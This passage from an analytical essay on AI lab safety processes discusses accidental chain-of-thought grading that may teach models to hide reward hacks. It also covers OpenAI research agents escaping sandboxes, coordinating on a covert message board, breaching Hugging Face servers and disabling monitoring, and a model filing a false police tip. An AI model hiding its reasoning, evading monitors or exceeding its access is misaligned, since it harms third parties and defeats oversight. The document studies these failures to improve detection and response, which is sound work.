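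Google also had a comparison, which most incident accounts lack. In a similar run after staff had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the scoring caused the silence, though a model might also become terser as it gets better at its tasks. This is still only one pair of runs, and a small run cannot show how quickly the same thing would happen in a large one. The passage Cheng quotes describes the effect on the model but not how staff discovered the problem.

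### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's case is larger and lasted longer. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some training data taken from older models. Separately, a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

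Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier episodes alongside this one. In Opus 4.6, a different technical error had the same result. It affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, but mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities, because Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to avoid the practice. It credits Anthropic and the evaluator METR with clearing the matter up.

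| Model | What happened | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether graders could see reasoning | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Second technical error | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same second error | About 8% |

The problem may have continued for some time. Citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* wrote that the exposure affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

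In the passage disclosing the error in Mythos Preview, Anthropic does not explain how staff found it, and notes in a footnote that it removed some content to protect intellectual property. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether someone was looking for the error or found it by chance. It had already occurred in two other models, which suggests that no routine check was designed to catch it.

Anthropic had other checks. Before training, it examined its environments (the tasks with their tools and graders) for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. Staff fixed the many problems this found, but the company had not measured how many it missed. A separate review looked for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. During training, automated monitors searched the episodes for misbehavior. As Anthropic describes them, these checks all look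 for bad incentives or bad behavior, and none is described as checking what the reward code can read. An environment could have sensible instructions and a well-behaved model and still pass the model's reasoning to the grader. This resembles the earlier example of reviewers who share a blind spot.

### How much harm the exposure did

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considered it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

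Anthropic reported that in some cases the exposed reasoning had gone to preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. One commenter on the forum copy noted that such a model could well mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. This was a reply to another commenter, who argued that the exposure had probably had no effect because the grader for a task such as filling in a spreadsheet would check only whether the spreadsheet was right. That argument is sound for graders that are simple code comparing an answer with a correct one.

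The commenter who cited the Opus 4.8 system card noted that exposure fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 without significantly changing the results of tests of stealth and of how easily the models could be monitored. But Opus 4.8 was worse at controlling its reasoning than other recent Claude models. This would be expected if exposure had taught earlier models some control, though many other things also change between models.

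Redwood Research conceded that Anthropic does not rely much on readable reasoning in its argument that its models are safe, so protecting it was not among the company's top priorities. It thought that Anthropic tries harder with the more central parts of its safety plan, and did not take these incidents as typical of the company's safety work. In the same essay, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, guessed that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidents were not the main reason. He suspected that Claude models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer, so training the answers to look good changes the reasoning too.

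### OpenAI's scan of past runs

The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the scoring. The models' willingness to describe their intent to misbehave seemed to be good evidence of this. OpenAI later discovered that it, too, had let the reasoning affect the scoring.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can read a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI ran it over past training runs and found that this had happened with several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 percent of the episodes. The scan can be repeated on every new model, unlike a lucky observation by one engineer.

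OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm, for two main reasons. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the company's measure of how well staff can monitor a model stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and found the same result.

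Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for OpenAI's methods to detect. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions. If graders with different instructions disagree 3 percent of the time, a 1 percent effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

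The reviewer then imagined that a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and that the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. That would be 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent, or 15 episodes in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model might learn never to mention the wish, while its reasoning on every other subject and the overall measure stayed the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 percent chance that something like this had happened. OpenAI staff considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

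OpenAI ran experiments in which similar or larger amounts of such training did not change several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research found these persuasive for the properties tested, but thought the training might affect rare admissions of bad intent differently. Redwood had also seen the post in draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information, so its agreement carries more weight than that of an outsider who read only the finished version. Even so, its reviewer warned that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

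The review also cautioned against focusing only on this mistake. Companies sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out. That may matter more than a small amount of accidental scoring, and testing the graders would not reveal it.

### Many groups and no owner

In an appendix to its essay on Anthropic, Redwood Research tried to explain how the fault could recur. It had no inside information about who did what, and it introduced its explanation with the words "wildly speculate." It suggested that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could independently expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for making sure none of them did.

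The repetition fits this explanation. If one person had been responsible for the rule across all environments, the first error in Opus 4.6 would have been an obvious reason to look for others. But other explanations fit too. The second error was limited to three areas of work, so it might have come from code that one team wrote and all three shared. Or somebody might have owned the rule and used a test that did not work. One commenter on the forum copy guessed that infrastructure and safety staff were not talking to each other, and another asked whether Claude had written the faulty change, but neither had evidence.

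Diffusion of responsibility, as studied in the laboratory, also fits only partly. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment all heard the seizure and knew that something was wrong, but no published account shows that anyone at Anthropic noticed the exposure and left it to a colleague. Redwood Research's suggestion doesn't require anyone to have noticed. People who build environments have a direct reason to check that their own tasks run and produce a score. Exposed reasoning interferes with neither, so each group could work conscientiously without ever checking for it.

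### How many episodes to read

Redwood Research estimated that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time, mostly spent reading exactly what the graders received in 100 randomly chosen samples. The formula that gave the chance of a fact coming up in a meeting also works here. If a share *p* of episodes has the fault and someone reads *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one faulty episode is in the sample is

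1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error | 1% | About 30,000 |

At two minutes each, 100 samples would take a little over three hours and 30,000 would take 1,000 hours. When the share of cases, *p*, is small, about 3/*p* samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

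The calculation gives the chance that the sample contains a faulty episode, but the reader must also recognize the fault, which Redwood Research made a condition of its estimate. If a reader overlooks half of the faulty episodes, the effective share falls from 8 to 4 percent, and 100 samples still give a 98 percent chance of catching the fault. But if nobody has told the reader that graders should not see the reasoning, the chance is close to zero however many samples they read. In the Opus 4 case, where Anthropic's priorities were unclear, a reader might have seen the reasoning in the grader's input without realizing it was a problem.

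Choosing samples well can greatly reduce the amount of reading. Faults of this kind are usually specific to an environment, so one episode from each environment is a better check than the same number drawn at random, which may include dozens from a popular environment and none from a rare one. It also helps to focus on the most influential parts of training. If all the faulty episodes in the first Opus 4.6 error had fallen within the last 1 percent of training, they would have made up as much as 1 percent of the episodes there, and about 300 samples from that part would have had a 95 percent chance of including one.

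### An owner, a sample and an automated test

Software can look for rare faults in more episodes than anyone has time to read. Redwood Research proposed taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning and scoring them again. If the score changes, the grader has access to the reasoning. Some graders give the same episode a slightly different score each time, so the test has to compare the change with the difference between two scores of an unaltered episode.

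A grader could pass this test if it receives the reasoning but its scores rarely change as a result. A more direct test would place a unique nonsense string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. This would catch the exposure even if the score stayed the same. Either test could run automatically whenever someone adds or changes an environment, and block faulty ones from training. A commenter on the forum copy pointed out that software companies routinely run such tests before releasing new code. Redwood Research thought one person could have built a reasonably dependable process in about two weeks.

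Somebody still has to be responsible for the check. The owner needs a list of every environment, including those that other groups added last week, because otherwise the test covers only the groups that remembered to ask for it. The owner also needs the authority to keep an environment out of training, or they can only report a problem to people who have a deadline and a working score. An internal audit department could confirm that the check has an owner and that the tests ran, without doing the daily work. Karau and Williams's findings favor one named person over a committee, since colleagues can then see whose contribution is missing. That person needs a deputy who knows when the duty passes to them, or the check will stop when the owner is away.

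Automated tests can fail silently too. If a test has reported no faults for six months, the system may have no faults, or someone may have disconnected the test. The owner can find out by planting a known fault from time to time. Anthropic did something similar when it fed a set of realistic reward hacks to the monitors that look for misbehavior during training. The monitors detected about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to raise a severe alarm. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise hacks that the monitors had reliably caught, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of those hacks fell below that threshold.

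People should keep reading samples even after the automated test works, because a test finds only the fault its author had in mind. Someone who reads what the graders receive may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. To keep this from becoming a formality, the owner could give each reader different environments and record who read which, since people who know that someone else is reading the same samples have a reason to relax.

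## Alarms that do not stop the work

When a check finds a fault, the warning changes nothing unless someone notices it, understands it and passes it to a person with authority, and that person acts. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 41 percent of warnings lead to action (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. Staff received at least three warnings in the seven weeks before it.

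### From the first note to the outage

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes. The agents could download software from an internal package server, but many of them were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. On May 12 an agent left a note on the server requesting a file it needed for its task. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board.

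By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around that time and noticed disallowed internet access. The company does not say which team this was or whom the team told. Constantin wrote that OpenAI "knew" in late May, but the report shows only that one team did.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised the alert about network probing. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

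The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4 their heavy use of the server made it unavailable, and on July 5 OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening a security incident. Over two days they blocked the routes they knew about, and they reported the flaw to the software's developer. As a side effect, the rebuild cleared the message board.

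OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after a response whose leaders did not know about the message board.

### From the restart to the discovery

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and later that day they set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

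At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so nobody there had decided to end it.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

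At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m., about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

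Accounts differ on how much of this OpenAI discovered itself. A company engineer told a security conference that staff did not realize the agents had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). According to the later technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, though the company needed information from Hugging Face to connect the two incidents.

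### Where the warnings failed

| Warning | Who noticed | How they understood it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 27 | Monitoring tool and on-call responders | A hacking test using a message board and moving through the network | Advice that the run could continue |
| July 5 | Monitoring systems and incident responders | An attacker's takeover of one server | Repairs, then a restart on July 7 |
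| July 19 | Monitoring tool and responders | Unusual use of credentials, later linked to ExploitGym | A stop after about five and a half hours |

Someone noticed the problem in every case. More monitoring might have warned people earlier, but it would not have changed how they responded to the warnings they had.

Interpreting alerts was harder. Responders have to work out both where the activity comes from and whether it should be happening. On June 27 the responders correctly identified the source, which may have made the probing look like expected activity, but even a hacking test should not have been moving through OpenAI's network.

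The information also did not reach the leaders of the July response. Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but the leaders were dealing only with a server that needed repair. If they had known that agents in separate tests were helping one another, they might have asked whether the tests should run at all.

In July, people did act quickly and competently on the problem as they understood it. They closed the known routes, but the agents found new ones. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had not added monitoring once it knew the server was a target. His criticism relies less on hindsight than criticism of the June decision does, because by July 5 the responders had seen the takeover themselves.

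Even the final shutdown was incomplete at first. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have." The stronger wording implies that staff had enough information to justify responding earlier. The post also acknowledges that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to early signs, and passed them on, contributed to the incident.

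California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Missing a sign and ignoring one require different remedies, and the technical report does not establish which occurred. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

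### What the outside investigators could examine

The only independent investigation covered little of this record of what people did. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May observation and the response on July 19 and 20. Virtually all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

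OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, but it agreed that they could describe the terms. The investigators also acknowledged a conflict of interest that payment rules cannot remove, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. They said this influenced some of their judgments during drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

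A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. An investigator with such access could ask the on-call staff whether they considered stopping the run on June 27 and whether they believed they had the authority to.

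### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The agents had been misusing the package server for weeks before anyone outside OpenAI suffered serious harm. People can gradually come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

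Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found an eroded ring. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it, and accepted the risk. They did the same when they found more damage after later flights.

Vaughan found the same sequence each time: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgment of the risk, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each successful flight then became evidence for the next review. Managers had largely followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. The rules required a review of each problem, and the reviews made the problem seem normal.

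On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. The engineers had relied mainly on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The link with cold became clear only when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on 4 of the 21 launches at 61 degrees Fahrenheit (16 degrees Celsius) or warmer, compared with all three of the colder launches. Postmortems at AI companies also usually lack a comparison between failures and uneventful cases.

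Vaughan's account fits OpenAI only in part. Staff may have continued the run on June 27 because they had become used to strange behavior from agents. But showing normalization would require evidence that staff had reviewed similar behavior before and come to accept it, and OpenAI has published none. On July 5 the staff plainly did not treat the takeover as normal. Shuttle engineers also had more than four years to get used to damaged O-rings, while the agents' message board was less than two months old.

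### Columbia and the burden of proof

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The original requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle. But foam had broken off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and NASA had come to treat the loss of foam mainly as a maintenance problem.

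The day after the space shuttle Columbia launched, staff reviewing the film saw foam strike the shuttle but could not see the damage. According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), NASA staff tried three times to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit from the Department of Defense, sometimes through informal channels. The head of the mission management team asked who had a requirement for the pictures, did not find the engineers who wanted them, and had the effort canceled. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

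The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to find out how serious it was. The board observed that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA normally required proof that it was safe. Warnings are usually incomplete at first, so a team that demands proof before looking further will reject most of the real ones along with the false ones.

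The burden of proof also matters when an agent does something strange in a test. If the alert is ambiguous, asking whether there is enough evidence to stop the run favors continuing, while asking whether there is enough evidence to let it continue favors stopping.

### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to such events.

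In one experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors read about a manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions, such as skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw. The story had three versions, with the same decisions but different outcomes. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be aligned in a way that saved the mission. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both significantly better than the manager whose mission failed.

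In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe storm, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reported that about 75 percent of this group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

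Both groups said they knew that the risk was 40 percent, but it felt safer to people who had heard about the earlier storms. It would have been reasonable for the participants who drove to conclude that storms were less dangerous than the forecast implied, but their answers don't suggest that they did. The decisions were fictional, so we can infer little about a company from the size of the gap. The first experiment is more relevant to companies because experienced NASA staff took part and reacted as the students did.

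A team that relaxes after a few harmless incidents is relying on weak evidence that its system is safe. Suppose that each time an agent escapes its sandbox, there is a 10 percent chance that it damages another company's systems. Three escapes in a row would cause no damage 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the fourth would still have a 10 percent chance of causing damage.

How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster avoided, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. OpenAI's staff could have summarized July 5 as "we contained a compromised server" or as "agents controlled our server for nine days, and we found out because it crashed." Both are accurate, but the second is more likely to make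 a reader ask what else the agents could have done.

A team can learn from a near miss only if someone records it. METR has asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a log, the next person on call could also check whether anyone had seen the same behavior before. Someone searching such a log on June 27 might have found the May observation.

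### The false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the delay "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

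Anthropic's delay was about as long as OpenAI's, which lasted 55 days, from the late May observation to the discovery on July 20. At OpenAI, a team noticed the early signs almost immediately, but the warning failed later. Most of Anthropic's delay passed before it noticed that anything had happened, so clearer rules about whom to tell would not have helped until a person or monitor had found the tip.

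A single action, such as submitting a false tip through a website form, is also harder to detect than a campaign by hundreds of agents like the one at OpenAI, which overloaded a server. Looking for such actions afterwards requires a record of everything the model sent to outside sites and someone to decide which entries deserve attention.

The tip was also a near miss, because spam filtering limited the damage. If a detective had followed it up, the model's action could have wasted police time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

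### How many false alarms to accept

Most alarms are false and stopping work costs money, which is easy to overlook after a disaster. If stopping a test costs $10,000 in lost computing time and work, and failing to stop it when there is a real problem costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 percent ($10,000 ÷ $1 million). A responder who is 95 percent sure that the alarm is harmless should still stop the test.

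The company also has to decide how sensitive its monitor should be. Suppose ten of 10,000 tests have a real problem, and staff stop a test at every alarm.

| Monitor setting | Real problems caught | False alarms | Cost of stopping | Cost of missed problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 5 | 10 | $0.15 million | $5 million | $5.15 million |
| Medium | 8 | 100 | $1.08 million | $2 million | $3.08 million |
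| High sensitivity | 9 | 500 | $5.09 million | $1 million | $6.09 million |

The medium setting is the cheapest, even though about 93 percent of its alarms are false. The high setting produces 401 more alarms but catches only one more problem, and 1 in 401 is well below the 1 percent needed to justify a stop. If a missed problem cost $10 million, the high setting would be the cheapest of the three.

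The table's figures hold only if people respond to every alarm. At the high setting about 98 percent of alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore them. If staff dismissed half the alarms at random, they would catch only 4.5 of the ten problems on average, and the total cost would rise to about $8 million. A company can therefore make itself less safe by adding alarms that nobody has time to investigate.

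If a stop cost only $1,000, because staff could pause a test and later resume it where it left off, the high setting would become the best, at about $1.5 million. A pause button that loses no work may therefore improve safety as much as a better monitor. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of task, agent or workload. These would also help in a case like July 19, when responders took hours to begin stopping the runs.

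In practice, nobody knows these losses precisely, and the damage from a runaway agent may fall on another company. OpenAI bore the loss from each interrupted test, while Hugging Face bore much of the harm from the test that continued. A company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high.

Staff also cannot assume that a system is safe because its monitor has raised no alerts. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

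### Who may stop a run

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI failed to stop a training run overnight after a bug reversed the sign of the reward. People could see the problem but had no way to act on it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident. OpenAI was training the model on ratings from hired labelers, so the bug taught it to produce whatever they would rate worst.

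A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language, so the model still wrote fluently. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

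The paper does not say whether any labeler tried to report the problem. It suggests a mechanism, like the andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would have let any labeler stop the training. When a worker on the assembly line pulls the cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. The cord is therefore mainly a way to ask for help, and most pulls need not stop production for long.

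Permission to stop a run may not be enough to get people on call to do it. Someone who stops a run can expect questions the next morning about the lost work, but nobody will know if stopping it prevented a disaster. A company that judges its responders by results will therefore teach them to let runs continue. Responders, like the manager in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, should be judged on what they knew when they decided.

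OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. If the rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had counted as severe, finding that ExploitGym was the source would not have been enough to let the run continue. The responders would also have had to show that its behavior was harmless.

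OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, which would cover the case of the sleeping researchers. According to its technical report, it also plans to centralize incident response, define which behaviors staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

These are sensible answers to the failures of May through July, but OpenAI already had a plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, included a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents. Whether the new rules work will depend on whether people use them when an alert is ambiguous and stopping is expensive. OpenAI could test that before the next incident by running drills and by counting how often responders pause a run and how often someone overrules them.

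After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Both stops were much larger than the one its on-call staff had thought unnecessary.

Deciding who can restart a run needs as much care as deciding who can stop one. On July 7 the server was working again and the known flaws were fixed, so restarting the evaluations may have seemed routine. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. A rule could let anyone on call stop a run but require a named person to approve restarting it, after hearing from everyone who had investigated the same tests. In July that would have included the responders from June 27, who knew about the message board.

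## Coordination between teams with different goals

A decision such as restarting a test affects several teams, which may have different goals. Researchers are waiting for results, security staff want to rule out another break-in, and product staff may need the model by a certain date. Each aim is reasonable, but a team that pursues only its own can spoil the others' work.

### A release as a system of teams

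The psychologists John Mathieu, Michelle Marks and Stephen Zaccaro introduced the term "multiteam system" in 2001. *Multiteam Systems* (Mathieu, Luciano and DeChurch, 2018) explains that, under the original definition, the teams pursue different immediate goals but share at least one more distant goal. Each also depends on at least one other team for what it starts with, how it works and what it achieves. The teams can belong to different companies, as Anthropic's evaluators and Irregular's engineers did.

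The teams' immediate goals and their shared goal form a goal hierarchy. In a model release, the shared goal might be a useful model whose risks the company has judged acceptable.

| Team | Immediate goal | What it needs from other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A more capable model | The safety team's findings about faults to correct |
| Safety | A reliable measure of the model's risks | The final version of the model, and time to test it |
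| Security | No theft or misuse of the model and servers | A list of who needs access, and to what |
| Product | A launch on the promised date | A finished model and the other teams' approval |

Teams can each reach their own goals and still fail at the goal they share. Suppose the safety team finishes testing on Monday, as planned. On Wednesday researchers improve the model with another round of training, and on Friday the product team launches it on time. Customers are now using a version of the model that nobody has tested for safety. Mathieu and colleagues judge a multiteam system mainly by whether it reaches the shared goal. They also consider how the work affects its members, since a project that leaves two teams resentful makes the next one harder.

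### Why coordination goes through a few people

Each of *n* teams could deal with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Four teams have 6 possible pairs, eight have 28 and twenty have 190. If every pair of twenty teams met for half an hour a week, each team would spend 9.5 hours a week in these meetings. If we count people instead of teams, four teams of ten contain 780 pairs, 600 of them between people on different teams.

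Companies therefore rely on boundary spanners, people who represent their own team to others and bring back what it needs to know. If each of the four teams appoints one, six links between them can replace the 600. Twenty teams need only 20 meetings a week if each meets with one central coordinator.

Relaying information through a coordinator gives it more chances to get lost. If a fact has a 90 percent chance of being passed on correctly in each conversation, it has an 81 percent chance of getting from one team to another through a coordinator. A coordinator who is overloaded or on vacation can also cut off many teams from each other at once.

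### Experiments on leading several teams

DeChurch and Marks (2006), in *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, tested whether leaders can learn to manage the links between teams. In the study, 384 students formed 64 systems of six people, and each system flew a simulated combat mission. In each system, one pair had missiles that could hit only aircraft, another pair could hit only ground targets, and two leaders directed both pairs by headset. Enemy bases had both kinds of target, so neither pair could destroy a base alone.

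In strategy training, leaders learned to plan the order in which the pairs should approach and attack. In coordination training, they learned to watch both pairs during the mission and tell each what the other was doing. Some leaders received one of these, some both, and some neither. The control training covered planning and monitoring, but not how the pairs should work together.

Strategy training explained 20 percent of the differences in how well the pairs coordinated with each other through talk. Coordination training had a smaller effect, mainly on whether the pairs acted in the right order. Neither kind of training changed how well the two members of a pair worked together. Systems whose pairs coordinated better with each other destroyed more bases. The correlation was 0.45 for coordination through talk and 0.63 for acting in the right order.

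But the training itself correlated only weakly with the number of bases destroyed (0.03 for strategy training and 0.22 for coordination training). The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaders can learn to improve coordination between teams, but much weaker evidence that training them would improve the final result. Expert observers rated strategy-trained leaders higher than the others, but the students they led did not. This suggests that someone who works out in advance how four teams will fit together may get little credit from any of them, and that the skill may be undersupplied as a result.

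In a later series of experiments, US Air Force captains operated simulated drones during a leadership course. Each system had a leadership team, a main operating team and a support team, with six seats each. The heads of the operating and support teams also sat on the leadership team, so they served as boundary spanners.

*Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems* (Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2012) examined 233 multiteam systems and found that more coordination did not always help. Performance could suffer when ordinary members coordinated directly across team boundaries. Coordination by leaders and boundary spanners helped only when it centered on the team that mattered most to the task at that moment. During a release, that might be the security team while engineers repair a sandbox, then the safety team once its tests are the last thing holding up the launch. Giving every team ten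 minutes in a weekly meeting does not shift the focus in this way.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013) studied how letting teams do their own planning affected performance in 210 multiteam systems. It made teams more proactive and ambitious, which improved performance, but it also led to excessive risk seeking and coordination failures, which hurt performance more. Earlier research on small teams working alone had mostly found benefits. A manager who has seen one team do well when it planned its own work could therefore wrongly expect the same from five teams that depend on each other.

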